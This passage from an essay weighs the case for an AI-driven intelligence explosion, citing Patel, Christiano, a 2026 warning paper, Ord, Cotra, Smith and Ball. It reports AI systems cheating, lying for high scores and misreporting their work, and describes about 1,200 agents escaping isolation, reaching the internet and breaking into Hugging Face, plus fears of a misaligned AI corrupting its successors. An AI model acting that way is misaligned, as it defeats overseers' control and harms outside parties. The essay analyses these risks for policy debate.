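Patel bases his comparison with mathematics on how fast AI progressed there. In 2023, he writes, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. About three years later, by his account, an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. He sees the same rapid progress wherever people can check answers and give an AI thousands of rounds of practice, including in programming contests. He thinks that once AI matches the best human researchers, algorithms will improve radically faster, and automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times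 more practice environments than exist now.

Christiano draws the same comparison. He expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, which introduces his November 2026 lectures.

The difficulty is that a round of practice can take a lot of time or computing power. Karpathy's agent ran five-minute experiments, so it could do a thousand in a row in three and a half days. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a thousand three-month runs in a row would take 250 years. Running them at the same time would avoid the wait but require a thousand times as many chips. Patel's extra practice environments would help less with pretraining than with the later stages of training.

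Small trial models partly get round this, and one group has found that language models can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. The strength of the comparison with mathematics therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. AI could improve those predictions, but nobody has shown that it can improve them enough to replace most large runs.

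### The warning of September 2026

Twenty-two researchers published the most prominent warning so far about this loop, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, on 28 September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are also among them, so the paper isn't independent of the earlier work on returns to research.

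The paper begins by reporting that AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. It also describes an automated pipeline that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though workshops can be less strict than main conferences. AI systems still disobey instructions, cheat and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

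Chan and colleagues then estimate how many researchers a company could run if its AI reached expert level without costing more to run than today's systems. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens to do up to a day of a researcher's work. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

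The paper's estimate of duration uses the same returns as the runaway case above but a shorter first doubling of 4.5 months, based on recent progress in training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation leaves out the bottlenecks. Its third doubling takes less time than a three-month training run, and its ninth takes about two weeks. Companies could keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues don't know how much either would help. They are also unsure about r. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of them the range of plausible values extends below 1. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and they lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

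Chan and colleagues claim that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion, that nothing known rules one out, and that the gains from automation are probably approaching the threshold. They don't predict that one will happen, and Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, summarises their position as "far from certain". Their claims are a fair reading of mixed evidence.

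The case for acting early doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion being likely. The paper concludes that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Governments take years to make policy, and AI companies hold most of the relevant data. If the pace of AI progress rose tenfold in a year and a half, laws and inspection systems begun after the first clear signs would arrive too late.

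### What runaway growth would change

Much of the time needed for testing and correction doesn't shrink as AI improves. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators published their account about six weeks later. At ten times the present pace, the field would have made more than a year's progress in those six weeks, and the models in the report would have been far out of date by the time it was published.

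In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues more generally that a faster loop would speed up the development of capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would also deprive people of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. And a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

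In some fields, defences could keep up. Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up cyberattacks and software repairs at similar rates. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

If AI progress sped up, the leader's advantage would grow even if rivals stayed the same number of months behind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. At ten times the present pace, four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's rate. A company or state with that advantage might escape the usual checks on its power, and rivals who saw it coming might be tempted to strike first.

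Christiano also thinks it would be hard to slow down later. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal the system or the methods behind it. He also doubts that current risk assessment would reveal problems in time. He therefore wants companies to slow down now, until their security and their control over the models are much better.

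All of this concerns the speed of AI development, and the rest of the world may change more slowly. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, written in February 2026, Cotra suggests that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform anything physical. She proposes measuring this by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in a calendar year once AI did all the intellectual work. If they made only one or two years of progress, even a very fast software explosion would leave some time to respond, whereas at a hundred years, even a modest explosion might not.

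### Danger without an explosion

The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters as much as its participants think. He wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not it "explodes" in 2027. He points out that AI went from failing at simple sums to outdoing mathematicians on very hard problems in about three years, and that nobody counts this as an explosion. He expects that AI, if it keeps improving at the present rate, will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

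The risk does not depend on a runaway loop. Christiano argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them only to cheat more cleverly. If so, the problem would get worse as models became more capable, however quickly that happened. Ordinary progress produced the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Someone who accepts all of Naam's reasons for thinking the loop is weak still has to explain what will keep superhuman systems under control when they arrive more slowly.

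Smith also claims that people could do little about an explosion. Halving the pace of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and only a complete halt would prevent it. He doesn't believe governments could bring about a halt, because whoever broke the ban would gain so much. He also doesn't expect safety research to keep up once progress runs away, because by then the AI would be doing that research and choosing its own aims.

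In this argument, a slowdown ends when the explosion starts. But Ord lists measures that would apply during the explosion, including a limit on monthly capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels. These might fail for the reasons Smith gives, but they would do more than delay the start. Even a two-year delay matters if companies use it to improve their security, and Smith accepts that slowing down could help safety research catch up if progress is steady. The strength of the loop therefore affects which policies could work, even if there is danger either way.

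### Ball on restricting the loop

Dean Ball warns that fear of the loop may lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease, or that ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. Companies have used AI in AI research for years, and every leading company's safety plans rely on AI to monitor agents, strengthen computer security and study how models work. The abilities that make AI dangerous are also useful. A system that can design a toxic chemical can also design a better material, and one that finds a flaw in a program lets the program's owner fix it.

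He favours some regulation. He would ban companies from handing control of AI development to AI, and he supports outside evaluators inside the companies, disclosure of worrying incidents, strong security and safety audits. Much of what Chan and colleagues propose is the same, but they also ask governments to prepare ways to limit how fast automated research can scale up. They share his fear that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

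Ball is right that a ban on using AI in AI research would be too broad, and it would also restrict safety work. But his firmest rule concerns autonomy, whereas most of the dangers of a runaway loop come from its speed. Even if people set every goal at a company, its models could improve faster than anyone could test them. Ball accepts that weak recursion could raise the risks significantly within about a year, and a limit on speed would address that possibility without banning the use of AI in research.
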